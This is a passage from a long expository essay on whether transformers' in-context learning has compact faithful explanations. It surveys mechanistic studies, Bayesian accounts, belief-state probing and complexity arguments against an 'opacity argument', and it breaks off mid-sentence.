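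Later work revised the account of what replaces in-context learning in this kind of task. According to *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025), the replacement is a hybrid strategy that uses both the labels in the context and pairings stored in the weights. In-context learning persisted when the context contained the same image as the query. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) saw a similar change in linear regression with an intermediate number of training tasks. The models first behaved like ridge regression and then specialised in the tasks they had seen. Carroll and colleagues explain this as a changing trade-off between loss and complexity. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) offers an explanation of why such strategies arise.

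Researchers disagree about whether the early and late solutions are different mechanisms. Gibson and colleagues treat the late change to recall as overfitting. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) instead explains the early, general solution as underfitting. On this view, there is only one mechanism, because the model is learning the memorising solution all along and a coarse approximation of it happens to generalise. This is hard to reconcile with the Markov-chain circuits, where one attends to matches and the other averages over the whole sequence, but it may be right for other tasks.

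Either way, a circuit found in an early snapshot of a model may fade before training ends. The final model then needs a new description, but not necessarily a longer one.

### Several mechanisms in one network

Mechanisms that coexist are better evidence for premise (2). In *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 2.4 million weights on series of vectors. In each series, a fixed matrix turns one vector into the next. The prompt interleaves segments from several series, and a label at the start of each segment identifies its series. When a label reappears, the model has to continue that series from where it stopped.

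The model has to use the label to predict the first vector after it, since nothing else identifies the series. From the second vector on, it could ignore the label and identify the series from the vector it has just seen. The matrices preserve length, for instance, so the vector's length would usually be enough. Daniels and colleagues found that the model largely ignores the label after the first vector. The model also learned to continue a resumed series well before it learned to restart one from its label, although using the label seems easier to a person.

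When Daniels and colleagues pruned the network's connections separately for the two predictions, the resulting circuits were completely distinct. Pruning can be misleading, but the difference in timing also points to two mechanisms. They found a similar gap in training snapshots of OLMo, an open language model, which could produce the second token of a translation well before the first. Describing the network therefore requires two accounts, with a simple rule for when each applies: the network uses the label to predict the first vector and the previous vector to predict each one after that.

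Kim (2025), in *Task Schema and Binding*, proposes dividing in-context learning differently, into recognising the kind of task and linking particular inputs to outputs. Kim gave models demonstrations that pair names with sports, such as "Tim" with "basketball", and replaced the output of a late MLP with its output from a prompt that pairs names with foods. The predictions shifted towards foods in every trial. To test the links between particular inputs and outputs, Kim copied the whole residual stream at the last position from a prompt that pairs Tim with basketball into one that pairs him with tennis. The model answered "basketball" in 62% of cases.

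The experiment doesn't establish Kim's conclusion that the mechanisms are separable. The residual stream already contains the MLPs' output, so the second patch also replaces the information about the kind of task. The two success rates aren't comparable, because any shift towards food words counts as a success in one test and only the exact answer counts in the other. The late MLP may also only make food words more likely, without representing the task. The distinction is still plausible. In the addition task that Hu and colleagues studied, about thirty heads seemed to convey mainly the format of the answer and only three conveyed the number to add.

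Different language models also rely on different strategies for the same prompt. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, tested 17 models on prompts where copying a nearby demonstration gives one answer and combining information from the whole prompt gives another, which fits the prompt's rule. About a third preferred the copied answer, a few showed no clear preference, and the rest preferred the answer that fits the rule. Training on documents that define word endings and then include questions about them shifted models towards the rule-based answer. An explanation of one language model may therefore be wrong for another, even if both solve many of the same tasks.

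### Outside the training range

A mechanism may also look more general than it is because experimenters tested it only on familiar inputs. Naim, Bolte and Asher (2026), in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, trained 12-layer transformers to predict values of polynomials from examples without noise. During training, the inputs and coefficients lay between −1 and 1. For the test, they drew the coefficients from a wider range, −σ to σ. These are the squared errors for straight lines:

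| σ | Transformer | Always predicting zero |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000009 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 0.62 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 4.3 | 11 |
| 10 | 27 | 44 |

Least squares makes no error at any σ, since two points determine a line. The last column follows from the variance of the target, $4\sigma^2/9$. At σ = 10 the transformer still does better than predicting zero, but its error is more than half the error from predicting zero.

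Naim and colleagues identify two causes of this failure. Transformers normalise the final vector before computing the prediction from it, which limits how large any prediction can be. Attention also concentrates on very few positions when the query lies far outside the training range, because larger scores make a softmax sharper. For example, doubling scores of 3, 0 and 0 raises the first position's share from 91% to 99.5%. But neither cause fully explains the failure, since models they trained either without the final normalisation or with flatter attention failed in much the same way.

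These results show that the least-squares formula describes such a model only near its training range. They don't show that the model changes to another mechanism beyond it, because the same weights and softmax could produce good predictions on small numbers and poor ones on large. A faithful description has to state the range in which the formula holds or include the effects that become important outside it. Either addition would make the description longer, but not obviously much longer.

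In *Illusion or Algorithm?*, Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025) similarly conclude that language models do not implement an independent symbolic algorithm for in-context learning. They tested Pythia models of many sizes on patterns of random tokens, which are unlikely to occur in training text. The models could continue these patterns, so in-context learning is more than memorisation. But they did worse when the patterns consisted of rare tokens, whereas a symbolic algorithm would treat all tokens alike.

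This rules out an exact rule that ignores which tokens it handles, but an approximate rule could still be short. An induction head matches vectors, and the vectors of rare tokens have had less training, so the same head might match them less reliably. The description would then need a term for token frequency, but not a separate mechanism for rare tokens.

### A few mechanisms and a switch

The natural reply to premise (2) is that a few mechanisms and a rule for choosing between them still make a short explanation. If a network has $m$ mechanisms, its description needs at most about

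$$L_{\text{switch}} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} L_i + L_{\text{stored}}$$

bits, where $L_i$ is the length of the description of mechanism $i$ and $L_{\text{stored}}$ covers what the network has memorised, such as the transition tables. A network that blends its mechanisms needs a rule for the weights instead of a switch. Variation between contexts therefore supports opacity only if $m$ grows with the number of tasks or if the switch has no short rule. A large $L_{\text{stored}}$ would also make the description long, but because of how much the network knows, not because its mechanisms change.

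In the Markov-chain experiments, $m$ doesn't grow. The same four methods account for models trained on 4 chains and on 2,048, and only the stored tables get longer. Language models also show some evidence of reuse. Yin and Steinhardt chose function-vector heads using 26 tasks and found that the same heads mattered for 19 others. Niu and colleagues found that Pythia models get better at in-context learning as they start to carry the answers to different tasks in a common subspace of the residual stream, though different computations could still produce those answers.

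Other results suggest that new tasks can require new parts. None of the heads behind the off-by-one addition task was a function-vector head, and Gao and Gao found additional heads that matter when the labels are ordinary words. But a new task can also require only a new direction for an existing mechanism to use, which adds a few thousand numbers to the description instead of a whole circuit. None of these studies counts the mechanisms a language model uses across a large sample of tasks, so we don't know how fast $m$ grows in such models.

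Some rule for the switch must exist, because the network's parameters implement it, but it is unclear how long that rule is. The rules identified so far are short. In Daniels and colleagues' model, for example, the switch depends on the position after the label, and in Qwen3-4B, repeated labels open the gate. Kim proposes that models rely less on the demonstrations when their prior for an answer is stronger. Across 28 combinations of task and model, the rank correlation was −0.6, which accounts for only about a third of the variation in ranks. Park and colleagues give precise weights, but they fitted them separately for each model and stage of training. A short rule for the switch would have to predict those weights.

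## Bayesian accounts and the missing mechanism

Two of the four methods in Park and colleagues' Markov-chain experiments retrieve stored chains and weight each one by how well it fits the sequence. This is Bayesian inference. A Bayesian predictor starts with a probability for every hypothesis, revises these probabilities using the data, and averages the hypotheses' predictions, weighted by the revised probabilities. Many researchers think that in-context learning in general is Bayesian inference. If they are right, one formula predicts a model's answers to every prompt, which seems to refute the opacity argument.

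Statisticians call the formula the posterior predictive:

$$p(y\mid x,D)=\int p(y\mid x,\theta)\,p(\theta\mid D)\,d\theta, \qquad p(\theta\mid D)\propto p(\theta)\prod_i p(y_i\mid x_i,\theta)$$

Here $D$ stands for the demonstrations, $x$ for the query, $y$ for a possible label and $\theta$ for a hypothesis about the task. The prior $p(\theta)$ is the probability of a hypothesis before the demonstrations, and the posterior $p(\theta\mid D)$ is its probability after them.

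### One formula, many mechanisms

Suppose there are only two hypotheses about the foo/bar task, and they are equally likely at first. Under one rule, an unpleasant sentence gets the label "bar" with probability 0.8, and under the other with probability 0.2. The prompt contains three unpleasant sentences, all labelled "bar". Each of them multiplies the odds in favour of the first rule by 0.8/0.2 = 4, so the odds end up at 64 to 1. The predicted probability of "bar" for another unpleasant sentence is

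$$\tfrac{64}{65}\times 0.8+\tfrac{1}{65}\times 0.2\approx 0.79$$

Very different procedures output this number:

- A table lists the answer for each number of "bar" labels among the three demonstrations: 0.21 for none, 0.32 for one, 0.68 for two and 0.79 for three.
- A running sum adds ln 4 for every "bar" and subtracts it for every "foo". The total of 4.16 is the log-odds of the first rule, and one last step turns it into a prediction.
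- A sampler picks a rule at random, generates three labels from it, and starts again unless all three are "bar". It then generates a fourth label. Over many repetitions, 79% of the fourth labels are "bar".

Interventions can distinguish these procedures even though their outputs are the same. If we ablate what one demonstration adds to the running sum, the odds fall to 16 to 1 and the prediction to 0.76. If we change the last entry of the table, the answer changes only for prompts with three "bar" labels.

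The procedures can also differ in how long a description they need. The same running sum works for any number of demonstrations, while a table with a separate entry for every sequence of twenty binary labels has $2^{20}$ entries, over a million. The formula gives the value of each entry, but a description that predicts the effects of ablations would also have to list which neurons hold each one. If training had scattered the entries haphazardly, that list would have over a million items. A short formula can therefore describe a network's behavior even when its mechanism takes a very long description.

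We can expect trained networks to fit the formula because training on next-token prediction minimises the average of $-\log q$, where $q$ is the probability the network gives to the correct label. For any prompt, this average is lowest when the network's probabilities equal the frequencies with which the labels follow that prompt. If each training prompt comes from a randomly drawn task, those frequencies are the posterior predictive. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, point out that this result holds for any architecture. It identifies the best function but doesn't establish whether a particular network can represent or learn it. So when a network matches the formula on its training distribution, we learn that training went well, but little about how the network works.

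In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can explain an information-processing system. The computational level covers what the system computes and why that is the right thing to compute. The algorithmic level covers the representations and steps it uses, and the implementational level covers the physical parts that carry out those steps. For example, a cash register adds prices because their sum is the right price for a basket of goods. It may add decimal digits from right to left or work in binary, and it may do either with cogwheels or transistors.

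The posterior predictive belongs to the computational level. The table, the running sum and the sampler are algorithms, and the heads and MLPs that carry out an algorithm are its implementation. The opacity argument is about algorithms and implementations, so a formula for the outputs does not directly refute it.

### How well the formula fits

The Bayesian account of in-context learning goes back to *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021), by Sang Michael Xie, Aditi Raghunathan, Percy Liang and Tengyu Ma. A document usually keeps to one topic or format, so a model that predicts text well has to infer this hidden concept from the words so far. Xie and colleagues propose that the model infers the concept shared by a prompt's demonstrations in the same way. They prove that an ideal predictor of such documents approaches the best possible answers as demonstrations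 accumulate, provided the demonstrations distinguish the right concept clearly enough from the others. They also trained small networks on artificial documents of this kind. As the theory predicts, both transformers and LSTMs learned in context, although LSTMs, an older design, have no attention heads and so must have used a different mechanism.

More recent theory asks how close a trained network comes to the ideal. Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, split the expected squared error of a network's prediction $M$ for the true value $f(x)$ into two parts:

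$$E\big[(f(x)-M)^2\big]=E\big[(M_{\text{Bayes}}-M)^2\big]+E\big[\mathrm{Var}(f(x)\mid D)\big]$$

The Bayesian prediction $M_{\text{Bayes}}$ is the average of $f(x)$ under the posterior. The first term, the Bayes gap, measures how far the network is from this prediction. The second term is the uncertainty that remains after the demonstrations, which no network can remove. Wakayama and Suzuki prove that the gap shrinks as the network trains on more and longer prompts. They also prove that when the prompts mix several types of task, the posterior concentrates on the right type exponentially fast. In the example with two rules, ten agreeing demonstrations would give odds of more than a million to one.

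The theorem is narrower than the paper's title. It assumes bounded inputs drawn independently from one distribution, and test tasks drawn from the same mixture as the training tasks. If the test inputs differ from the training inputs, the bound on the gap grows with the difference. The network in the theorem also gives every demonstration equal attention. This makes sense when the order of the demonstrations is irrelevant, but it rules out selective heads like Gao and Gao's readers. So even if a language model came equally close to the Bayesian prediction, it would have to use a different mechanism.

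A stronger test is whether the account predicts something that researchers did not build into it. Park and colleagues fitted weights to each network, whereas *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, by Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, derives weights of this kind from a rule. It considers two Bayesian predictors: a memorising predictor $M$, whose prior contains only the training tasks, and a generalising predictor $G$, whose prior covers every task the experimenters could have drawn.

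In one of their settings, each task is an urn with a fixed mix of coloured balls. Suppose ten draws have given seven red balls and three blue. The generalising predictor adds one imaginary ball of each colour to the counts and gives red a probability of 8/12, or 67%. If training used only two urns, one with 90% red balls and one with 50%, the memorising predictor gives the 50% urn about twice the weight of the 90% urn, and gives red a probability of 63%.

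Wurgaft and colleagues model the network's output as $wM+(1-w)G$, where

$$w=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\eta}}, \qquad \eta=\gamma N^{1-\alpha}(L_G-L_M)-\ln 2\,\big(K_M^{\beta}-K_G^{\beta}\big)$$

$N$ is the number of training steps, and $L_M$ and $L_G$ are the average losses of the memorising and generalising predictors on the training data. $K_M$ and $K_G$ are their description lengths, which Wurgaft and colleagues estimate by compressing the code and data each predictor needs. The memorising predictor has the lower loss but a longer description, because it has to store all the training tasks. Early in training, the difference in length outweighs the difference in loss, so the network generalises. As $N$ grows, the difference in loss counts for more, until it outweighs the difference in length and the network memorises.

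They tested this on urns, linear regression and a classification task, fitting $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ to some of the networks' outputs without using the networks' weights. With these three numbers, the rule explained an average of 97% of the variance in the regression outputs and did about as well in the other settings. It also predicted that the time until memorising takes over grows faster than linearly with the number of tasks, which the urn experiments confirmed up to a point.

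This short rule describes a switch between mechanisms, at least for small networks with two strategies. But $K$ measures the length of programs the researchers wrote, not the complexity of circuits the network learned. The exponent $\beta$ has to account for the difference, and its fitted value falls as the network's MLPs get wider. Wurgaft and colleagues regard the assumed link between a predictor's length and how hard it is for a transformer to implement as a crucial limitation.

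*Learning Source Structure* (Feder and Urbanke, 2026) compares transformers with a Bayesian predictor outside the training conditions, where successful training does not guarantee a match. In one experiment, every token encoded a pair of symbols, and each half followed its own Markov chain. After training, Feder and Urbanke scrambled the 64 token labels, so the two halves no longer changed independently. A predictor that assumes they do cannot learn the new source, however long the sequence. Feder and Urbanke also changed the transition tables mid-sequence and compared two networks trained on coins with different ranges of bias.

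| Quantity | From Bayes' rule, in bits | Transformer, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Saving over 256 tosses from training only on coins with bias 0.2 or 0.8 | 2.290 | 2.293 |
| Excess loss per token with scrambled labels, after 1,024 tokens | 2.299 | 2.309 |
| Extra loss when both transition tables change, twice that for one | 0.345 | 0.350 |

The second row is particularly good evidence for the account, because the transformer does badly by almost exactly the amount the formula predicts. We wouldn't expect a network that had learned a loose collection of tricks to fail in this way.

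However, the fit depends on the network's size and training. When the pairing of symbols was hidden and changed with every sequence, two-layer transformers had an excess loss of 0.13 to 0.14 bits per token after 1,024 tokens, compared with 0.038 for the Bayesian predictor and 0.124 for a predictor that ignored the pairs. Eight-layer models with more training reached 0.040. The formula describes what training approaches, but a particular network may still be far from it.

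### Which prior, and does order matter?

The best-known evidence against the account comes from *Pretraining Task Diversity and the Emergence of Non-Bayesian In-Context Learning for Regression* (2023), by Allan Raventós and colleagues. They trained transformers on linear regression with a fixed set of hidden vectors $w_1,\dots,w_M$. The best strategy on the training distribution is to average these vectors, weighted by how well each fits the demonstrations:

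$$\hat w=\frac{\sum_j w_j\,e^{-E_j/2\sigma^2}}{\sum_j e^{-E_j/2\sigma^2}}, \qquad E_j=\sum_i (y_i-w_j\cdot x_i)^2$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. With few training vectors, the transformers behaved like this formula. Above a certain number they behaved like ridge regression instead, which treats every vector as possible, and they solved tasks that had not occurred in training. This is a worse strategy on the training tasks, so Raventós and colleagues called it non-Bayesian.

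Wurgaft and colleagues reply that ridge regression is also Bayesian, with a bell-curve prior over all vectors instead of a prior limited to the training vectors. They think researchers should ask under what assumptions in-context learning is Bayesian. They also dispute the finding by Raventós and colleagues that, above the threshold, longer training only brings a network closer to ridge regression. The networks that Wurgaft and colleagues trained kept drifting slowly towards memorising.

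This defence makes the account harder to refute. If researchers may choose the prior after seeing the outputs, almost any sensible predictor counts as Bayesian. A theorem by the statistician Bruno de Finetti applies to exchangeable predictors, which give the same probability to a sequence of observations in any order. Under mild conditions, the predictions of an exchangeable predictor match those of a Bayesian predictor that, with some prior, treats the observations as independent draws from one unknown source. If the prior is left open, researchers can therefore test only whether the order of the observations matters.

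Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested a consequence of exchangeability called the martingale property. A model's prediction should not change, on average, when the model first extends the data with its own guesses, since these add no information. In the example with two rules, the probability of "bar" after three demonstrations is 0.7908. Suppose the model generates a fourth label for another unpleasant sentence and then predicts the fifth:

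| Generated label | Probability of generating it | Probability of "bar" for the fifth |
|---|---|---|
| "bar" | 0.7908 | 0.7977 |
| "foo" | 0.2092 | 0.7647 |

The weighted average of the last column is again 0.7908. By contrast, a model that predicts "bar" with probability 0.9 after a "bar" and 0.5 after a "foo" fails the test, because after a "bar" its average prediction one step later is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.86 rather than 0.9.

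Falck and colleagues gave Llama 2, Mistral and several GPT models fifty simulated coin tosses and had them generate more. When the models generated 25 tosses, most stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian predictor, though GPT-4 often did not. When they generated 100, more models fell outside that range. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, all models except GPT-3.5 clearly failed in the setting the paper shows. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed when the data were sentences about patients' symptoms and diseases. In Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, uncertainty fell more slowly with additional data than it should in a Bayesian predictor. Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

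The failures on long sequences are weaker evidence than the others because, as Falck and colleagues note, rare lapses accumulate. A model that departs from Bayesian prediction at 1% of steps does so at least once in 22% of 25-step sequences and 63% of 100-step sequences. Falck and colleagues therefore mostly tested short sequences, where accumulated lapses are a less plausible explanation for the failures on bell-curve data.

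Gao and Gao's reordering test supports the same conclusion. These results rule out a Bayesian predictor that treats demonstrations as interchangeable, though not one whose prior expects order to matter, as it does in most text. But such a prior would need a longer description, and nobody has written one down for a language model.

Comparing predictions can also hide differences between posteriors. Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, give a regression example where two priors lead to the same average prediction, although one implies a single likely value and the other implies two. To recover the posterior, they have a transformer extend a prompt many times, and then they compute the hidden quantity from each completed sequence. They tested this on a network trained on coin tosses with every bias equally likely. After a prompt of 32 tosses with five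 ones, the share of ones in the completed sequences closely followed the distribution given by Bayes' rule. With an empty prompt, the same procedure recovered the prior.

The method describes the network's behaviour in more detail, but the posterior it recovers is still a property of the outputs. A table, a running sum and a sampler that make the same predictions would have the same implied posterior. The procedure also relies on exchangeability, so it would be hard to apply to language models that drift over long sequences.

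### Looking for the posterior inside the network

The Bayesian account would extend to the algorithmic level if something in the network corresponded to the posterior. Agarwal and colleagues looked for this in small transformers on tasks whose exact posterior they could calculate. In one task, a prompt reveals a random one-to-one pairing of twenty inputs with twenty outputs, one pair at a time. The network trained on 100,000 of the about $2.4\times10^{18}$ possible pairings, so it can't have memorised them all. For an input that has not yet appeared in the prompt, every unused output is equally likely. The transformer's predictions came within 0.001 nats of this on average.

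A network can get the same answer as it would by weighing quintillions of hypotheses if it simply rules out outputs that have already occurred. An attention head that attends to earlier outputs and lowers their logits would be enough. The integral in the formula defines the right answer, but a network can compute that answer without representing any hypotheses.

Agarwal and colleagues also tested Mamba, an architecture that updates a running state instead of using attention. Like transformers, it tracked the hidden state of a changing process very well, but it retrieved stored pairs less reliably. Inside the transformers they found keys at right angles to each other, which makes stored items easy to tell apart, and values arranged by how uncertain the posterior was. They emphasise, though, that their claim of Bayesian inference concerns the function from inputs to outputs.

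More direct evidence comes from hidden Markov models, processes that move between states nobody observes and emit a token at each step. The posterior over the hidden states, given the tokens so far, is called the belief state. If the current belief state is the row of probabilities $\eta$ and the next token is $z$, Bayes' rule gives the new one as

$$\eta'=\frac{\eta\,T^{(z)}}{\eta\,T^{(z)}\mathbf 1}$$

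Each entry of the matrix $T^{(z)}$ is the probability of emitting $z$ while moving from one given state to another. Multiplying by the column of ones, $\mathbf 1$, adds up the entries, so the division makes the new probabilities sum to one.

A belief state can contain more than the next-token probabilities. For example, a process might emit 0, then 1, then a random bit, and repeat. An observer who joins at an unknown point is equally likely to see 0 or 1 next, and this is still true after the observer has seen "1 0". But if the token after "1 0" is 0, the one after that must be 1, whereas a 0 seen immediately on joining could be followed by another 0.

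In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues trained small transformers on such processes and fitted linear probes to their activations. One process has three hidden states, and its belief states form a fractal when plotted as points in a triangle. A two-dimensional projection of the 64-dimensional residual stream closely reproduced this fractal. The fractal emerged in the projection during training and disappeared when the researchers shuffled the pairing of belief states with inputs.

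A second process emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 only if the first two differ. It has 36 belief states, many of which imply the same next-token probabilities. Shai and colleagues could not recover these states from any single layer, but they could from the combined activations of all layers. Distances between these activations matched distances between belief states much better than they matched distances between next-token probabilities ($R^2$ of 0.95 against 0.31). So a network can spread even a simple, well-defined quantity over all its layers, and a single linear map can still recover it.

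Shai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether the network uses these representations to carry out Bayesian updates. They also mention a hand-built transformer for the second process that solves the task perfectly without representing the belief states linearly, so the arrangement they found is not the only possible one.

The same geometry appears in language models that were not trained on these processes. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open models sequences of 20,000 tokens from 40 hidden Markov models, most of them newly designed. Linear probes recovered the belief states with $R^2$ values of 0.83 to 0.99 at the best layer. But Qwen3.5-9B's outputs were typically about as accurate as those of a predictor that uses only the last three to five tokens, so its activations contained more information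 about the hidden state than its outputs reflected.

Balcells and colleagues also intervened on the directions their probes had found. Inserting the appropriate belief state left predictions about as good as before, while inserting an unrelated one made them much worse. This shows that the predictions depend on these directions. But every belief state determines the next-token probabilities, so later layers might be using only those probabilities. In one of the four families of processes, no linear probe could distinguish the belief state from the next-token probabilities.

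Other studies go beyond decoding. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) trains small transformers on the behaviour of interacting agents and patches the belief state about one agent at a time. It then compares the network's output with what Bayes' rule predicts for the altered combination of belief states, and concludes that the network has learned how predictions depend on them. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) sets a stricter standard by requiring that a proposed set of internal states also reproduce the transitions between states on new data. This matters here because a snapshot of activations leaves out the algorithm's update step.

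Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, work out how attention can approximate the update. Bayes' rule works through the tokens in order, and each step needs the result of the one before. An attention layer handles all earlier tokens at once and adds up what it finds. Piotrowski and colleagues therefore replace the exact rule with a sum of separate corrections:

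$$r=\pi+\sum_s\big(p(\text{current state}\mid z_s)-\pi\big)$$

Here $\pi$ contains the probabilities of the hidden states before any tokens, and $z_s$ is the token at position $s$. In the example with two rules, which is a hidden Markov model whose state never changes, $\pi$ gives the first rule a probability of 0.5. A single "bar" would raise this to 0.8, a correction of 0.3. Adding three such corrections gives 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4, which isn't a probability, while the correct value is 64/65. But an MLP can still convert 1.4 into the right answer, because 1.4 corresponds to three demonstrations that agree.

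Piotrowski and colleagues found this division of labour in one-layer transformers. After attention, the activations formed a fractal that differed from the belief states and matched the sum of corrections. The MLP then turned this fractal into the shape of the belief states. The theory also predicts the attention pattern. If the process moves to each of the other two hidden states with probability $x$, then what a token reveals about the current state shrinks to $1-3x$ times its previous value at each step. With $x=0.15$ this factor is 0.55, and attention to earlier tokens fell at close to this rate.

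Feder and Urbanke propose a similar split for their larger transformers, in which attention collects statistics such as counts and the MLPs learn to turn them into a prediction. The adaptive layers that Raj and Reddy studied show that some tasks need more than this split, because which statistics are worth collecting depends on earlier results.

### Whether a law of behaviour explains

Cognitive scientists had a similar dispute about Bayesian models of people. In *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment?* (2011), Matt Jones and Bradley Love criticised research that derives human behaviour from optimal inference and ignores mechanism. They compared it to behaviourism, which also tried to explain behaviour without considering what happens inside the head. They also argued that Bayesian updating is little more than counting votes, so the substance of a model lies in its hypotheses and its prior.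 Researchers, they said, often chose these without measuring the environment.

Nick Chater and colleagues replied in *The Imaginary Fundamentalists* that nobody holds the position being criticised, since Bayesian researchers do study algorithms, representations and neural circuits. David Danks and Frederick Eberhardt argued that models of optimal inference explain why a behaviour is a good response to the task. Researchers may lose that part of the explanation if they add a mechanism without showing that it is also reasonable.

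Jones and Love's point about priors carries over to language models. In the experiments with urns, coins and Markov chains, researchers generated the training data themselves, so they knew the prior exactly and could write it in a line or two. For a model trained on ordinary text, the prior has to cover every task that the text makes more or less likely. Gao and Gao's models never learned to sort words by their third letter, so a Bayesian account must give that rule almost no prior probability. But the researchers had to test the models to find this out. A complete list of such probabilities might be as long as the weights, so the short formula, once $p(\theta)$ is written out, might not give a shorter description of the model.

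When the prior is short, the formula is a compressed explanation of the network's outputs on ordinary prompts, and Feder and Urbanke's results show that it can also predict unfamiliar cases. But it isn't a faithful explanation in the sense the opacity argument requires, because it has no terms for heads or layers and can't predict the effects of ablating them. To that extent, it describes which answer the network should compute instead of how the network computes its answer.

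The replacement is still useful, because a known target narrows the search for a mechanism. A network that matches the posterior predictive must preserve every difference between prompts that affects the prediction, so researchers can look for those differences. Piotrowski and colleagues went further by combining Bayes' rule with the fact that attention adds up separate contributions. From this they derived an attention pattern that they could check against the trained network.

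## The claim that no compact algorithm exists

Knowing the right answer to every prompt makes it easier to look for a mechanism, but there may be no short mechanism to find. Premise (3) of the opacity argument is that a faithful description must be nearly as long as the network itself. This doesn't follow from the computation being spread out or dependent on context, so it needs a separate argument.

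### Tic-tac-toe and Go

Tic-tac-toe allows 255,168 games, yet a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody knows a comparable set of rules for Go, although people have long tried to condense the game into instructional books. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) use this contrast in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* to explain why trained networks may be hard to describe briefly. They think Go needs very many rules, and that however many someone writes down, the rest still matter a lot.

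Suppose that good play takes a million rules and that the $k$-th most important rule is worth $1/k$ as much as the first. The first thousand rules then provide 52% of the total value and the other 999,000 provide the rest, so someone who relied on a short book of these rules could become a decent player but never a strong one.

People understand the code that defines and trains an image classifier, which takes fewer than 100 lines. Training then produces millions of weights, and nobody can say how the classifier tells a cat from a dog except by pointing to those weights. Lillicrap and Kording argue that most of the information in the weights comes from the world, much of which is arbitrary. Balloons, for example, are made of rubber or foil, children and clowns often hold them, and a famous song has red ones. No principle yields these facts, so a system must store them to use them. Lillicrap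 and Kording therefore expect broadly capable systems to be hard or impossible to compress.

One of Lillicrap and Kording's own figures counts against premise (3), however. They report that networks trained on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, can't readily be compressed below about 100,000 free parameters. AlexNet, one such network, has about 60 million weights. If compression to that level preserved what the network does, the description would be about 600 times shorter than the network, and the network would be far from irreducible. Lillicrap and Kording add that people couldn't understand the compressed versions either, but this supports the separate claim that networks are incomprehensible.

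The example of Go also leaves out time. A program of a few lines can play Go perfectly by trying every continuation to the end of the game, but it would never finish. Go seems to lack a short rule that is also quick to apply. Similarly, some trained networks have short descriptions that are slow to use. AlphaGo Zero learned Go only by playing against itself, so its training code, the rules of the game and a list of the random numbers drawn would determine all of its weights, provided the hardware repeated every step exactly. If a short formula generated the random numbers, as is usual, a few pages would describe the network completely. Nobody would accept those pages as an explanation, because using them means repeating the training. Premise (3) is therefore plausible only for descriptions that take a reasonable time to use. Language models can't be described briefly in this way, because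 their training text takes up more space than their weights.

Lillicrap and Kording do not claim that a short description is impossible. They suggest that researchers may one day find an intermediate language in which someone could write a Go-playing network directly, without training it. Gao and Gao built a transformer by hand, without training, for a toy version of the foo/bar task, but they did not do the same for a language model.

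### Complex systems

Hendrycks and Hiscott compare AI models to the weather and the brain. Meteorologists don't follow individual molecules, and few psychologists try to explain a person's behaviour neuron by neuron. Such systems have huge numbers of components with many weak, nonlinear connections, and their behaviour doesn't reduce easily to simple mechanisms. Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that AI models are systems of the same kind and that their complexity is part of what makes them powerful.

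They also argue from size. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation people can keep in mind takes up perhaps a paragraph, less than a kilobyte. If a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, engineers could presumably have built a far smaller model. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could decide whether an image contains a pedestrian, someone would have solved that problem long ago.

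Compressing a terabyte to a kilobyte shrinks it by a factor of a billion, but a factor of a thousand would be enough to refute premise (3). The argument also concerns the whole model. A paragraph explaining how a model uses demonstrations wouldn't let engineers shrink the model to a paragraph, because the model would still need its vocabulary, grammar and knowledge of capitals.

Their point about rare cases is harder to answer. They argue that a summary of a model's main features leaves out the cases in which no simple rule gives the right answer, and that risks often arise in these cases. This can happen easily. Gao and Gao's attention law worked for twelve demonstrations but failed for eighteen. A short description may be faithful only because researchers allow a large error or test it on a narrow range of prompts.

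However, Hendrycks and Hiscott still see a use for better tools. They recommend starting from patterns of activity across many neurons, and they report using such patterns to make models more honest and to remove dangerous knowledge. A task vector is a pattern of this kind. Their objection is therefore to explanations built up from neurons and circuits. If their approach works, some behaviour can be described compactly in terms of these patterns, which is evidence against irreducibility.

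Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, had already drawn a more hopeful lesson from complex systems. They agree that explaining an AI system piece by piece fails to show how it works as a whole, but they argue that researchers can uncover its functional organisation with the coordinated strategies biologists use to study living things. A heart has an enormous number of molecules, but people can still explain how its chambers and valves pump blood. This is a good reply to the claim that complexity rules out mechanisms, though the same strategies may not work for transformers.

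*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* describes some sceptics' stronger claim that faithful explanations become more complex as systems do, so fast that they end up useless. The little evidence on in-context learning suggests otherwise. Gao and Gao's description fits Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights, using the same steps at different strengths. This covers only one simple task in one family of models, so it can't settle how explanations grow in general.

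### Most functions have no short description

A mathematical argument for premise (3) starts from how many functions there are. Consider functions that take 20 bits and return one bit. There are $2^{20}=1{,}048{,}576$ possible inputs, and the output for each can be 0 or 1, so there are

$$2^{1{,}048{,}576}$$

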